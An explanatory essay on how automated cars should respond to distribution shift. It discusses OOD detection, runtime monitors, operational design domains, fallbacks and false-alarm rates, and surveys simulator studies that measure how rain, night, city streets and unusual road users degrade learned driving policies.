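# Choosing a safe response to distribution shift in automated driving according to its cause

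## Why the cause of a shift matters for the response

An automated driving system steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle based on sensor data. It usually relies partly on machine-learning models trained on recorded or simulated driving. These models tend to do well on inputs like their training data, but rain, nightfall or a route out of town can produce inputs that differ from it. A difference between the conditions in training and the conditions in use is called a distribution shift, and an input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Engineers can add a runtime monitor, which watches the system in use and raises an alarm when its output may be unsafe, but the alarm does not determine what the car should do next.

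In *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) argued that the safe response depends on what has changed. They give the example of a car whose model turns camera images into steering and throttle commands. Its engineers gathered the training data in towns when it was not raining, so rural roads and rain are both out of distribution (OOD). A monitor that only separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones gives the same alarm for both, but Rahiminasab and colleagues propose different responses. On the rural road, the car should return control to the human driver if nobody has sufficiently analysed the hazards of rural driving. In rain, it should switch to a more conservative driving model to compensate for the loss of grip, if that poses less risk than returning control to a driver who is unaware of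 the situation. Rain and road type are shift factors, meaning single, describable conditions that can change.

### The argument and its two conditions

This advice is good only if four conditions hold. The two shifts must threaten the car in different ways, which is plausible because rain lengthens the braking distance, while a country lane may have tractors, blind bends and no kerb. Each response must also suit one threat better than the other. A model that drives slowly and leaves long gaps compensates for lost grip, but it is less clear that it can handle a type of junction it has never seen. The responses must carry risks of their own, since otherwise the car could always hand control to the driver, whatever the cause. Finally, the car must be able to tell rain from road type while there is still time to act. Rahiminasab and colleagues tested only whether the factors can be told apart,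 using a neural network and images from the CARLA driving simulator.

The training images in that experiment came from rural roads and highways in light and moderate rain, so dry roads and roads in heavy rain both counted as OOD. Extra caution makes sense in heavy rain, but on a dry road it would probably only cause delay. An OOD alarm is therefore little help in choosing a response unless its cause is known.

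The two "ifs" in the advice have to be settled at different times. The first is whether anyone analysed the hazards of rural roads during the car's development, which engineers can establish before the first trip and store. The second is whether a conservative model is less risky than an inattentive driver, which depends on how hard it is raining, how fast the car is going and what the driver is doing at that moment. The car has to estimate this on the road by comparing expected harms in some way.

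The example applies each test to only one of the two cases, and I see no reason for that beyond brevity.

The cause of a shift is one input to the choice of response, alongside the state of the driver and the extent of the hazard analysis. A rule based on cause alone might switch the car to a conservative model in rain and hand control to the driver at the edge of town. But the driver may be inattentive in either case, and the conservative model is a sound choice in rain only if someone has checked how it drives in rain, since its training data may also have been dry. An alert driver may therefore be the better choice in a downpour, and a car that cannot rouse its driver on a country lane should slow down or stop. The rule would also call for two incompatible responses on a wet country lane, where both the weather and the location have changed.

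### Kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the data changes. If $x$ is the input, such as a camera image, and $y$ is the correct output, such as the label "pedestrian", then $p(x)$ describes how often each input occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes which outputs are correct for a given input.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example |
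|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | A vision model that learned from daytime images goes to work at night |
| Label | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians |
| Concept | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | The same view of an empty road calls for the left lane in the UK and the right lane in the US |
| Semantic | The set of possible $y$ | The classes already known | A detector that never learned the class "bicycle" meets one |

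*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) both give the formulas for covariate and label shift. The formula for concept shift follows Hodge and colleagues. The bicycle example comes from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), which contrasts it with night-time driving, where the categories are familiar but performance may drop.

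The names are less settled than the table suggests. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" as the heading for both label and concept shift, and they illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats concept shift and semantic shift as the same thing. The type of shift still matters in practice, though. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the model should not make any prediction when a new class appears, because the right answer may not be among its outputs. At night, the right answer is still among the outputs, but the model predicts it less often.

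Rain can cause two of these types of shift at once. Drops on the lens change the image but not the correct label, which is covariate shift. A wet road also increases the stopping distance at a given speed and brake pressure, which is concept shift for a model that predicts stopping distance from those two inputs. The conservative model in the 2022 example addresses the loss of grip. It helps less when the camera no longer detects the pedestrian, although a lower speed gives the car some extra time to respond.

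Knowing the type of shift is not enough to choose a response. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the general point that interventions and risks differ even within one type. Hodge and colleagues list causes of covariate shift that include heavier rain or fog than the designers expected and hardware faults such as a camera that produces blurred images. Slowing down is a reasonable response to fog, but a car with a faulty camera should probably end the trip, because driving slower would not fix the fault.

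### The operational design domain and the fallback

Designers also define an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they built the system for. The ODD need not match what the model has learned, as Hodge and colleagues show with a traffic sign detector. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car meant for the European market. The model may also fail to learn a rare European sign from a handful of training images, even though that sign is inside the ODD. The way engineers tune the training can also keep the model from learning a sign that is in the data.

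The rural road in the 2022 example could be either kind of gap. If the designers never analysed rural hazards, they have little basis for including rural roads in the ODD, and the system should not be driving there. If they did the analysis but collected too few rural images, the road is inside the ODD and the weakness is in the model. More data would fix the second problem at the next update, but the car still needs a way to respond until then.

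A fallback takes over the driving task when the normal system should not continue. SAE International (2016), the engineering body whose vocabulary the industry uses, defined it as a response in which the user or the automated system either continues the driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. A system failure that affects the driving, or an exit from the operational design domain (ODD), triggers the fallback. An unfamiliar input inside the ODD doesn't clearly fit either trigger, which is one reason to have a runtime monitor.

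Who provides the fallback depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Up to Level 2, the human drives or supervises throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task while it is on. At Level 3, a person in the car remains the "fallback-ready user", who must respond in time to a request to intervene. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, this person also determines whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition. At Levels 4 and 5, the system provides its own fallback. Levels 3 and 4 overlap slightly, since SAE International's announcement of the 2021 edition mentions some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to occupants at Level 4.

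Handing control to the driver on rural roads therefore requires a car with a driver in it, at Level 3 or below. Regulators now have to plan for cars without one. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The 2022 advice for rural roads cannot be followed in such a car, which can only drive on more cautiously, ask for outside help or stop.

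A minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state that the vehicle seeks when the trip cannot or should not continue. The title of a 2022 Stanford Center for Internet and Society post on SAE's levels calls the term ambiguous. The word "minimal" can overstate the safety of a stop, since a car stopped on a hard shoulder faces very different risks from one stopped in the middle lane.

### Safe fail, and the responses available

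Rahiminasab and colleagues describe the purpose of identifying causes as a "safe-fail mechanism". Hansson (2006) had already described this idea in *Safe Design* as negative feedback, in which a device shuts itself down when it fails or when its operator loses control. His examples are the safety valve on a steam boiler and the dead man's handle, which stops a train when the driver falls asleep. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, then sorted 24 principles of safety engineering into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards.

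Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied the four categories to learned models. His example of safe fail is the reject option, in which a model with low confidence declines to answer and a human examines the case. He also explained why low confidence is an unreliable trigger on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's confidence typically grows with an input's distance from the decision boundary, where the model changes from one answer to another. This is reasonable where training data are plentiful. Where there are none, the boundary's position reflects the assumptions built into the model and is weak evidence about the world, so an OOD input can receive a confident answer that no data support. Varshney recommended that a human always examine inputs with rare combinations of features.

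A moving car rarely has time for manual examination. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, restricted it to applications with sufficiently long time scales. They wrote that on a scale of milliseconds, only options similar to a dead man's switch remain. For self-driving cars, they mentioned changing to a backup system or to a lower level of autonomy, such as full control by the driver. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise paired monitoring functions with "graceful degradation", such as notifying the driver to take control. The 2022 argument adds that the choice between such options should depend on the cause of the shift.

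The comparison with trains flatters the car. A train halts on a track that signals can keep clear, whereas a car that halts on a motorway becomes an obstacle. Sinha and colleagues give the case of a delivery drone that lands when its object detection fails, and someone has to make sure that it does not land on a busy road. They also point out that a robot must always choose some action, even while its monitor reports that a model is unreliable. For a car the options run roughly from the mildest to the most drastic:

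- Keep the same model and widen the margins, with a lower speed, longer gaps and no overtaking.
- Avoid the condition, by taking another route or waiting for the rain to pass.
- Switch to a conservative driving model, a second controller (learned or hand-written) that gives up speed or comfort for larger safety margins.
- Hand over to a person in the vehicle.
- Request remote assistance, meaning advice or confirmation from a person outside the vehicle, who usually does not steer it.
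- Stop in a minimal risk condition, off the road if the car can get there and in its lane if it cannot.

Mild responses are not always enough, even when the cause is clear. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes a car following another on a highway when it starts to rain. The brakes are less effective on a wet road, so a gap that was safe in the dry may become too short before the car can react. The car can drop back, but that takes time, and the vehicle in front may brake hard in the meantime. The Fraunhofer researchers therefore set thresholds for the car's remaining braking capacity and the time it needs to be safe again. These thresholds determine whether the car may continue or must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, the sequence of actions that ends in a minimal risk condition.

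Engineers must first rank conditions by how much harm they do, or the monitor will raise alarms over harmless changes, such as dry roads after training in drizzle. In use, the car must detect a shift, identify its cause, choose a response and carry it out in the time its speed and the traffic allow. Finally, engineers must test the whole process, because an early mistake affects the later steps. For example, a car that mistakes a dirty lens for rain will slow down but keep driving with the lens still dirty.

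## Why detecting a shift does not make the car safe

A simpler policy would skip the search for a cause. The car would measure how far its inputs have moved from the training data and, past a set limit, stop or hand over control. Sikar and Garcez (2024) take this position in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, arguing that a model's output is safe to use only up to a certain amount of shift, beyond which the automated system must give up control. The policy is attractive because it needs no list of possible causes and responds to unforeseen hazards in the same way as familiar ones.

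### One threshold on one factor

Sikar and Garcez tested the idea by changing image brightness. They recorded about 21,000 camera frames on two simulated circuits, along with the steering angles of a conventional controller, and measured how well neural networks could predict those angles. They then made 241 versions of each frame, including the original, by adding the same whole number, from −120 to +120, to every pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the largest shifts turn much of the picture plain black or white. At +120 the network no longer steered. At +80 it could barely follow the controller, so they put the limit of safe use between +40 and +80, with a similar limit for darker images.

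A car on the road isn't told that an image is 60 units too bright, so it needs a measure it can compute from the image. Sikar and Garcez compared the histogram of a new image, which counts how often each pixel value occurs, with that of a training image. An overlap of 1 means the histograms are identical, and below 0.40 the car would defer to a human operator. They report the overlaps for 20 random pairs of frames. The rule rejects every image shifted by 80, but it also rejects 14 of the 40 images shifted by only 40, which they regard as safe. The overlap depends heavily on which training image the car uses for comparison. In one pair, brightening the second image by 40 raised the overlap from 0.63 to 0.72, while darkening it by 40 cut the overlap to 0.26.

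Sikar and Garcez's experiment, which they call a toy example, shows that steering gets worse as brightness moves away from the training conditions, and that a crude measure based on histograms can roughly follow the decline. That measure cannot set a limit for other factors, because a histogram ignores where the pixels are. A left-hand bend and its mirror image have identical histograms but need opposite steering. The test also used recorded frames, in which a steering error does not change the car's path, so the results don't show whether the car would have left the road at +60 or recovered. Sikar and Garcez measured only steering error and did not test having a driver take over or stopping the car, so it remains an assumption that either would be safer past the limit.

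### Familiar inputs and correct outputs

Any threshold on shift assumes that a model does well near its training data and badly far from it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object that "familiar" and "correct" are different things. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

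Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs and $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer for input $x$. An ideal safety monitor would accept exactly the inputs in the model scope, whereas an ideal OOD detector would accept exactly the inputs from the training distribution.

These two ideals differ when the model generalises, meaning it is right about an unfamiliar input. The OOD detector then raises a false alarm, and the car loses the use of a working model. They also differ when the model is wrong about an input similar to its training data. The detector then raises no alarm, and the error reaches the rest of the car's systems.

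The training distribution has no sharp boundary either. Guérin and colleagues brightened a standard set of small photographs that a network had classified with 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 80% at a brightness factor of 2, to 55% at 3 and to 38% at 4. Labelling some of these images OOD requires choosing a brightness threshold. A detector that rejects the images at factor 2 discards four correct answers for every error it stops. Model scope avoids this ambiguity, but it is specific to one model, so a software update can change it even if the roads and the weather stay the same.

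To measure the gap, Guérin and colleagues took three image collections as the familiar data and combined each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly on purpose to cause an error. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios. They then used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, which never confused a familiar image with an unfamiliar one.

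Even this detector missed a median of more than 7% of the network's errors across 18 experiments with new classes, and it did worse on altered and adversarial images. Every error it missed was on a familiar image. With altered and adversarial images, it also rejected many correct answers, which could not happen with new classes because the network is always wrong about them.

These were image classifiers, most of them working on small pictures of everyday objects or house numbers, so the 7% does not apply to cars. The figure also depends on what share of the images show new classes. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. In a test with 100 images of each kind, it makes 106 errors, and a perfect OOD detector flags 100 of them, or 94%. If only one image in 100 shows a new class, the classifier makes about seven errors per 100 images and the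 detector flags one. Ordinary driving is probably closer to the second case, so OOD detection could miss a much larger share of errors on the road than in a benchmark.

Monitors usually learn what is normal from the whole training set, including the images that the network gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues left those images out for one monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with hardly any increase in false alarms. They also compared six monitors and found that the best at spotting unfamiliar images was not always the best at catching errors, so the monitor that engineers rank highest can depend on which of the two abilities they score.

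### From a wrong output to a dangerous movement

Even a monitor that caught every wrong output would not show which errors endanger anyone. Sinha and colleagues consider assessing a model's uncertainty about its inputs an important first step, but not sufficient for monitoring a whole robot. In their example, a delivery drone might fail to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed or a nearby tree, and missing the tree is far more likely to cause a collision. They therefore want engineers to trace how uncertainty passes through planning and control, and to measure it by its effect on the task. In a car, an odd sculpture beside the road could set off the same alarm as an odd object in the lane.

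How long errors last also matters. Sinha and colleagues distinguish sporadic errors, which a robot may tolerate, from consistent errors that a lasting shift produces. Suppose that a car's camera takes ten frames a second and its detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a given pedestrian for a whole second is one in ten billion. If they share a cause, such as dark clothing at night, the car may miss one pedestrian in ten for the entire encounter. The error rate is the same in both cases, and real systems fall somewhere between them.

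Distribution shift pushes a car towards the dangerous end of that range. Engineers train a vision model on shuffled images from many trips in different weather, but on any one trip the car will probably drive in only one kind of weather. If the model performs poorly in that weather, its errors will come in long runs.

The vehicle's own behaviour also affects the situations it encounters. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that flies slowly and carefully while learning how others move. Its predictions can become dangerously inaccurate once it flies aggressively. A conservative response could cause the same problem, since a car that slows sharply on a motorway may provoke overtaking and braking that were rare in its training data.

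### How many alarms are real

Rare shifts create a further problem, even for a detector that looks accurate. Suppose that 1% of driving minutes contain a shift, and that a detector raises an alarm in 95% of those minutes and in 5% of all the others. Out of 10,000 minutes, 100 contain a shift and 95 of them produce an alarm. The other 9,900 minutes produce 495 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

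$$P(\text{shift} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

The result depends heavily on how common shifts are. The same detector gives very different results in a dry region and a wet one, if its training data came from dry roads:

| Minutes with a shift | Real alarms per 10,000 minutes | False alarms per 10,000 minutes | Share of alarms that are real |
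|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |

If every alarm triggers a handover, the driver in the 1% case has to take control about 3.5 times an hour, about three of them unnecessarily. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make a system slow and lead its operators to distrust it. After five false alarms, a driver may respond slowly to a sixth that is real. If each handover does the same expected harm whether or not the alarm is real, a handover after a real alarm has to prevent more than six times that harm for the policy to break even. A driverless car that stopped at every alarm would stop about every 17 minutes.

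A "real" alarm in this calculation means only that conditions have changed. If the model can handle half of the shifts, about 8% of alarms occur in conditions it cannot handle. The calculation also leaves out errors in familiar conditions, which even a perfect OOD detector does not flag.

A better detector would help, but its false-alarm rate would have to be much lower. If shifts occur in 1% of minutes, that rate must fall from 5% to about 1% for half of the alarms to be real, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be real. The car could also wait for a second alarm before acting. If shifts last for several minutes and false alarms are independent, acting only on alarms in two consecutive minutes raises the share of real ones to nearly 80%. However, at 100 km/h the car travels another 1.7 km while it waits. A practical monitor would compare frames over a second or two instead, but false alarms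 that close together often have a common cause, such as low sun, so they would repeat.

False alarms matter less when the response is mild. Slowing down slightly after a false alarm usually delays the trip by a few seconds, so it is reasonable even when only 16% of alarms are real. A handover or a stop needs stronger evidence. Methods that identify the cause of a shift could provide some of that evidence, because they could distinguish heavy rain from an unusual but harmless sky.

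### The case for keeping the detector

OOD detection may still be necessary, even though it is not sufficient, because a hazard that nobody foresaw has no entry in the hazard analysis and no dedicated check. Sinha and colleagues argue that monitoring during use is essential because engineers generally cannot identify everything in a robot's environment that affects its learned components. Hodge and colleagues expect OOD detection to be a vital component of a "safety cage", a layer of checks around the learned model.

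A monitor cannot simply check model scope instead of unfamiliarity. The car does not have the right answers while it is driving, and engineers can compute the scope only on labelled data, which they lack for conditions they did not anticipate. Every monitor in use therefore relies on indirect signs of error, such as unfamiliarity. Guérin and colleagues object to the target that researchers set for OOD detection methods, but they write that most of these methods can detect errors without modification.

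Even without an OOD detector, the car may have some warning of an unknown hazard, such as a wheel sensor detecting a slip or radar detecting an obstacle that the camera has missed. OOD detectors can also miss the hazards that nobody foresaw. Hodge and colleagues describe a "feature gap", in which an object differs in meaning from anything in the training data but has a familiar texture or shape. A detector that relies on such features may not flag it.

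Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested how far different monitors complement each other. Their model finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against its ODD. An OOD monitor checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges lie within the usual range of the training images. A model-scope monitor compares signals inside the network with those that accompanied correct detections in training. On 2,212 synthetic images from Google Earth, the model was wrong about 20% of the time by a strict standard of accuracy. Per 1,000 images, the monitors performed as follows:

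| Monitor | Errors caught, out of 202 | Correct outputs rejected, out of 798 | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 46 | 159 | 22% |
| OOD | 41 | 150 | 21% |
| Model scope | 40 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 24% |

The monitors catch largely different errors, since their combined total is not far below the sum of their separate totals. But the three together still miss about half of the errors, and three in four of their rejections are false alarms. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems. The images came from a simulated landing approach, so the figures are weak evidence of how a driving monitor would perform.

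A second test gives the defenders better evidence. Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images with glare, blur, fog or noise but left the aircraft's position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not help. With moderate out-of-focus blur, the model was wrong on 42% of the images. The model-scope monitor caught fewer than a quarter of those errors, while the OOD monitor caught all of them. This is probably because the model-scope monitor depends on the network's internal signals, which the blur also disturbs, while the OOD monitor uses only the image.

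The perfect score overstates the OOD monitor's usefulness, because the monitor rejected every blurred image, including the 58% on which the model was right. In the thickest fog, it rejected 95% of all images, although the model was right on 71%. It was also unreliable on frosted blur, another corruption, where it missed about five errors in six at medium strength. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such corruptions are fairly rare. That may hold for a broken camera, but fog can last for hours, and rejecting nearly every image does not determine what should drive the car in the meantime.

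Guérin and two of his 2022 co-authors contributed to this work, so critics of OOD detection now include it alongside other monitors. Dario and colleagues propose running the three monitors in sequence. The ODD and OOD monitors filter inputs before the model processes them, and the model-scope monitor then checks what the model has done with the rest. They also limit the term "OOD monitoring" to checks on the input alone. Many published "OOD detectors" use the network's internal features or outputs, and an alarm from one is not enough to determine whether the input was unusual or the model misread an ordinary one.

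In their 2025 review, Hodge and colleagues similarly criticise researchers who treat "in distribution" as if it meant "safe", and point out that a system can operate safely in conditions it has never encountered. They give the example of a ground robot whose training images all showed white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, since the colour has no bearing on avoiding obstacles, but neural networks often become highly uncertain there. They therefore favour detectors that ignore features irrelevant to the task. They also treat OOD detection as only one part of monitoring, which must cover sensors, context and the model's outputs as well, and accept that different alarms may call for different actions.

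*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as one of five design questions, along with which threats to cover, what the monitor must guarantee, how the system should recover and how to evaluate the result. Most earlier surveys concentrated on detection because most of the research did. Ferreira and colleagues show that recovery needs separate thought, because a backup sensor can help when a camera fails but not when the car meets an overturned truck, where a second camera would show the same unfamiliar scene. If the object belongs to none of the model's classes, they advise against any recovery that relies on a better answer from the model.

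## How much harm each kind of shift does

A car can match its response to the cause of a shift only if engineers have worked out in advance which conditions may change and what each change damages. They can start with the ODD, which already lists many of these conditions, and add factors from driving datasets. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) uses the Shifts dataset, which covers six locations, three seasons, three times of day, and dry weather, rain, sleet and snow. The paper also lists changes unrelated to weather, such as vehicles in unexpected places, erratic movements and traffic violations.

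Engineers can then note which part of the driving task each factor affects. The entries below follow from how a car's parts work, so they are hypotheses to test, not measurements.

| Shift | Perception | Tyre grip | Prediction of others | Map and traffic rules | The fallback itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops and reflections disturb the image | Lower | Drivers may leave longer gaps | Water can hide markings; lower limits may apply | The conservative model may never have learned rain |
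| Fog or glare | Short range or washed-out image | Little change | Others see the car late | Signs and signals are hard to read | The driver may see no better than the camera |
| Night | Low contrast, short range | No direct effect | Pedestrians appear late | Mostly unchanged | Others may overlook a stopped car |
| Snow | Covers lenses and road edges | Much lower | Drivers follow wheel tracks, not lanes | Markings disappear | Snow may block the hard shoulder |
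| Unfamiliar road type | New layouts and clutter | Depends on the surface | New habits and vehicles | Map gaps, different rules | There may be nowhere safe to stop |
| Unusual road users | Missed or mislabelled objects | No effect | Learned patterns of movement fail | Emergency vehicles may override priority | A stopped car may block an ambulance |
| Failed traffic signal | Often none | No effect | Drivers negotiate who goes first | The rule for the junction changes | Many cars may ask for remote help at once |

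Of the cases in the table, the failed traffic signal is the one that a monitor that checks whether images look familiar is most likely to miss. The camera may capture the dark lamp clearly, but the correct action at the junction has changed.

Engineers cannot prepare a separate response for every row at once, so they need to rank the rows. A simple way is to multiply the share of driving time in which a factor occurs by the extra failures it causes per hour and the average harm per failure. If a car spends 20% of its hours in darkness and 1% in snow, and failures are equally severe in both, snow must cause 20 times as many extra failures per hour to do as much harm overall. Rarity only affects which response to prepare first, because the car still needs a response to snow when it is snowing.

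Severity is hard to judge from appearance, so *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) scores recorded traffic scenes by danger, using measures such as the time left before a collision. It also calculates what would have happened if a road user had continued along its lane at the same speed. A scene where a driver brakes early may look uneventful but scores highly on this second test. *SafeShift* keeps the highest-scoring scenes out of training and uses them as the shifted test set, which gives engineers a way to find dangerous shifts that no weather label would reveal.

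### Changing one factor at a time

Weather and traffic records can supply the frequency of each kind of shift, but measuring the extra failures it causes requires experiments. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, described each driving environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). They trained driving policies (models that drive from camera images) mostly on rural roads on dry summer days with other cars. They then tested them in environments that differed in one, two or three factors.

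The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the policy's steering changed what the camera saw next. They took place in VISTA, a simulator that builds its images from recordings of real drives. Each episode lasted up to 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or just under seven seconds, and counted as a success if the car got through all of them without a failure such as a collision or leaving the road. There were 100 episodes per setting, or about 11 minutes of driving. The average drops, relative to each policy's own result in its training conditions, were as follows:

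| Change | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Car to animal | 10% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Rural to urban, and day to night | 28.6% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, and car to animal | 22.3% |
| Autumn to summer, and day to night | 68.8% |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81.0% |

These drops reflect unfamiliarity as well as difficulty. Policies trained at night lost 67% when driving by day, so darkness alone does not explain the drops.

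Which shift does more harm also depends on the policy. *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023) used the same simulator to measure how much of each run a car completed before failing. A policy without pretrained features did worse in snow (14%) than on a rural road at night (30%), while one that used features from a large pretrained model did better in snow (96%) than on the rural road at night (89%).

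The harm a shift does also depends on the car's sensors. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained policies on recordings that included both sun and rain. Camera policies that imitated human drivers crashed in 9% of sunny runs and 1% of rainy ones. With lidar, which measures distances with a laser, the figures were 65% and 73%. A ranking of shifts therefore applies only to the model and sensors tested, and engineers should repeat it after a major update.

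### Why the drops do not add up

If city streets and darkness each removed 31% of successes independently, together they would remove about 52%. The measured drop was 28.6%, less than for either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges visible again at night. Season and time seem to interact in the opposite way, with a drop of up to 81%.

The 81% is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the large drop may come from the policy itself. Only a policy trained in spring can face a change from spring to summer, and the spring policy was the weakest of the three that Mallak and Maalouf compared. It averaged 45% success under shift, against 52% for summer and 51% for winter. A cleaner test would use the same policy to measure each change separately and then both together.

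Their results for BLIP-2 allow that comparison for some pairs. BLIP-2 is a large model that others had already trained to connect images with text. The driving policy receives BLIP-2's numerical description of each patch of the image and learns only how to steer from it. After training on rural roads on dry summer days, it performed as follows:

| Test setting | Factors changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
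| Rural, summer, dry, day, cars | 0 | 100.0% |
| Night | 1 | 92.1% |
| Urban | 1 | 60.6% |
| Urban, night | 2 | 84.8% |
| Urban, rain | 2 | 80.7% |
| Urban, animals | 2 | 63.6% |
| Winter, snow | 2 | 99.1% |
| Urban, night, animals | 3 | 86.0% |

Darkness lowers this policy's result by 8 points in the country but raises it by 24 in the city. With 100 episodes, chance would typically move a result by five points or less, so the gain is probably not noise. Street lighting might explain the gain at night, but not the 20 points that rain adds. Another possible explanation is that the recordings come from different streets and the dry daytime ones are harder to drive. In 2023, Wang and colleagues also found the dry city by day the hardest of these three city settings, with 62%, compared with 81% in rain and 78% at night. The two studies are not independent, however, because they used the same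 simulator and Maalouf worked on both.

This policy averages 89% over the five single changes, which hides its failures in the city. An engineer who saw only the average might choose the same response for night and city streets, or no response for either. The separate figures show that the city needs attention first.

Averages can also mislead about the effect of changing more factors at once. The policy's mean success rises from 87.6% with two changed factors to 89.8% with three. Mallak and Maalouf treat this rise as a sign that factors interact, but it could come entirely from the choice of settings. The three-factor average covers only three settings. One is a snowy rural road, where success was 98.7%, and none is a dry city street by day. The five factors allow 95 shifted combinations, some of them unrealistic, such as snow in summer, and this policy was tested on 15.

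### Is rain really mild?

Mallak and Maalouf call moderate rain "relatively benign" on its own. Whether that holds for a real car depends on what their simulator, VISTA, changes when it rains. Amini and colleagues write that VISTA first updates the car's position with a kinematic model, then finds the nearest recorded frame and redraws it from the car's new viewpoint. A kinematic model calculates motion from speed and steering geometry, without the forces between tyre and road, and they never mention friction in their description of the simulator. Rain in VISTA therefore probably changes only the picture, so the simulated car would brake and corner as if the road were dry.

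The 7% drop then estimates only the harm to perception, so it is not evidence for or against the 2022 advice to drive more conservatively in rain, which was about lost grip.

Even as a measure of perception, the rain figure has a narrow basis, because only one test in the BLIP-2 results isolates rain. In that test, a policy that had also learned from dry city streets and from night driving scored 93.1% in the city in rain, 6.9 points short of a perfect score. That matches the reported average drop of 6.86%, so the rain figure probably comes from this one strong policy, whereas the 31% for night is an average that includes much weaker policies. Among policies with BLIP-2 features, scores drop 7.9 points at night and 6.9 in rain, so the two shifts are about equally harmful.

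The effect of rain also looks mild partly because the test episodes are short. A policy that fails in 7% of seven-second episodes fails about once every 100 seconds. Simulated episodes may be harder than ordinary driving, so this rate doesn't predict how often a car would crash. Engineers should still keep rain on the list of factors that need their own response until they have tested the car on wet roads, or at least in a simulator that models friction.

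### When the situation calls for new behaviour

Replacing a car with an animal reduced driving performance by only 10% on average. Mallak and Maalouf explain that the swap changes the object's meaning more than the scene's geometry, so the steering task stays much the same. Changes in road users reduce performance more when they require the automated car to do something new.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, tested this in the CARLA simulator with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, and only the intended change differs, which avoids the problem of comparing different streets. Success fell by an average of 22.8% across seven learned driving models. For the four strongest, they combined the success rate with CARLA's driving score and compared four kinds of change:

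| Kind of change | Examples | Average drop in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| The car needs an unfamiliar behaviour | A fully blocked road, pedestrians walking along the lane | 53.6% |
| The car must steer around something unfamiliar | A new obstacle, a car parked at an odd angle | 33.6% |
| A familiar reason to slow down looks different | An animal instead of a pedestrian, stickers on a stop sign | 7.2% |
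| Something irrelevant appears | Roadworks in the next lane | Smallest of the four |

The category "unusual road users" covers both mild and severe shifts. The models mostly slowed down for animals, though detectors missed or misclassified compact animals such as pigs more often than upright ones such as deer. When pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo, which uses a pretrained vision-language model, collided in 87% of cases. It often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there and tried to follow it. A list of factors for a real car should separate new appearance from new behaviour, since slowing down may be enough for the first but not the second.

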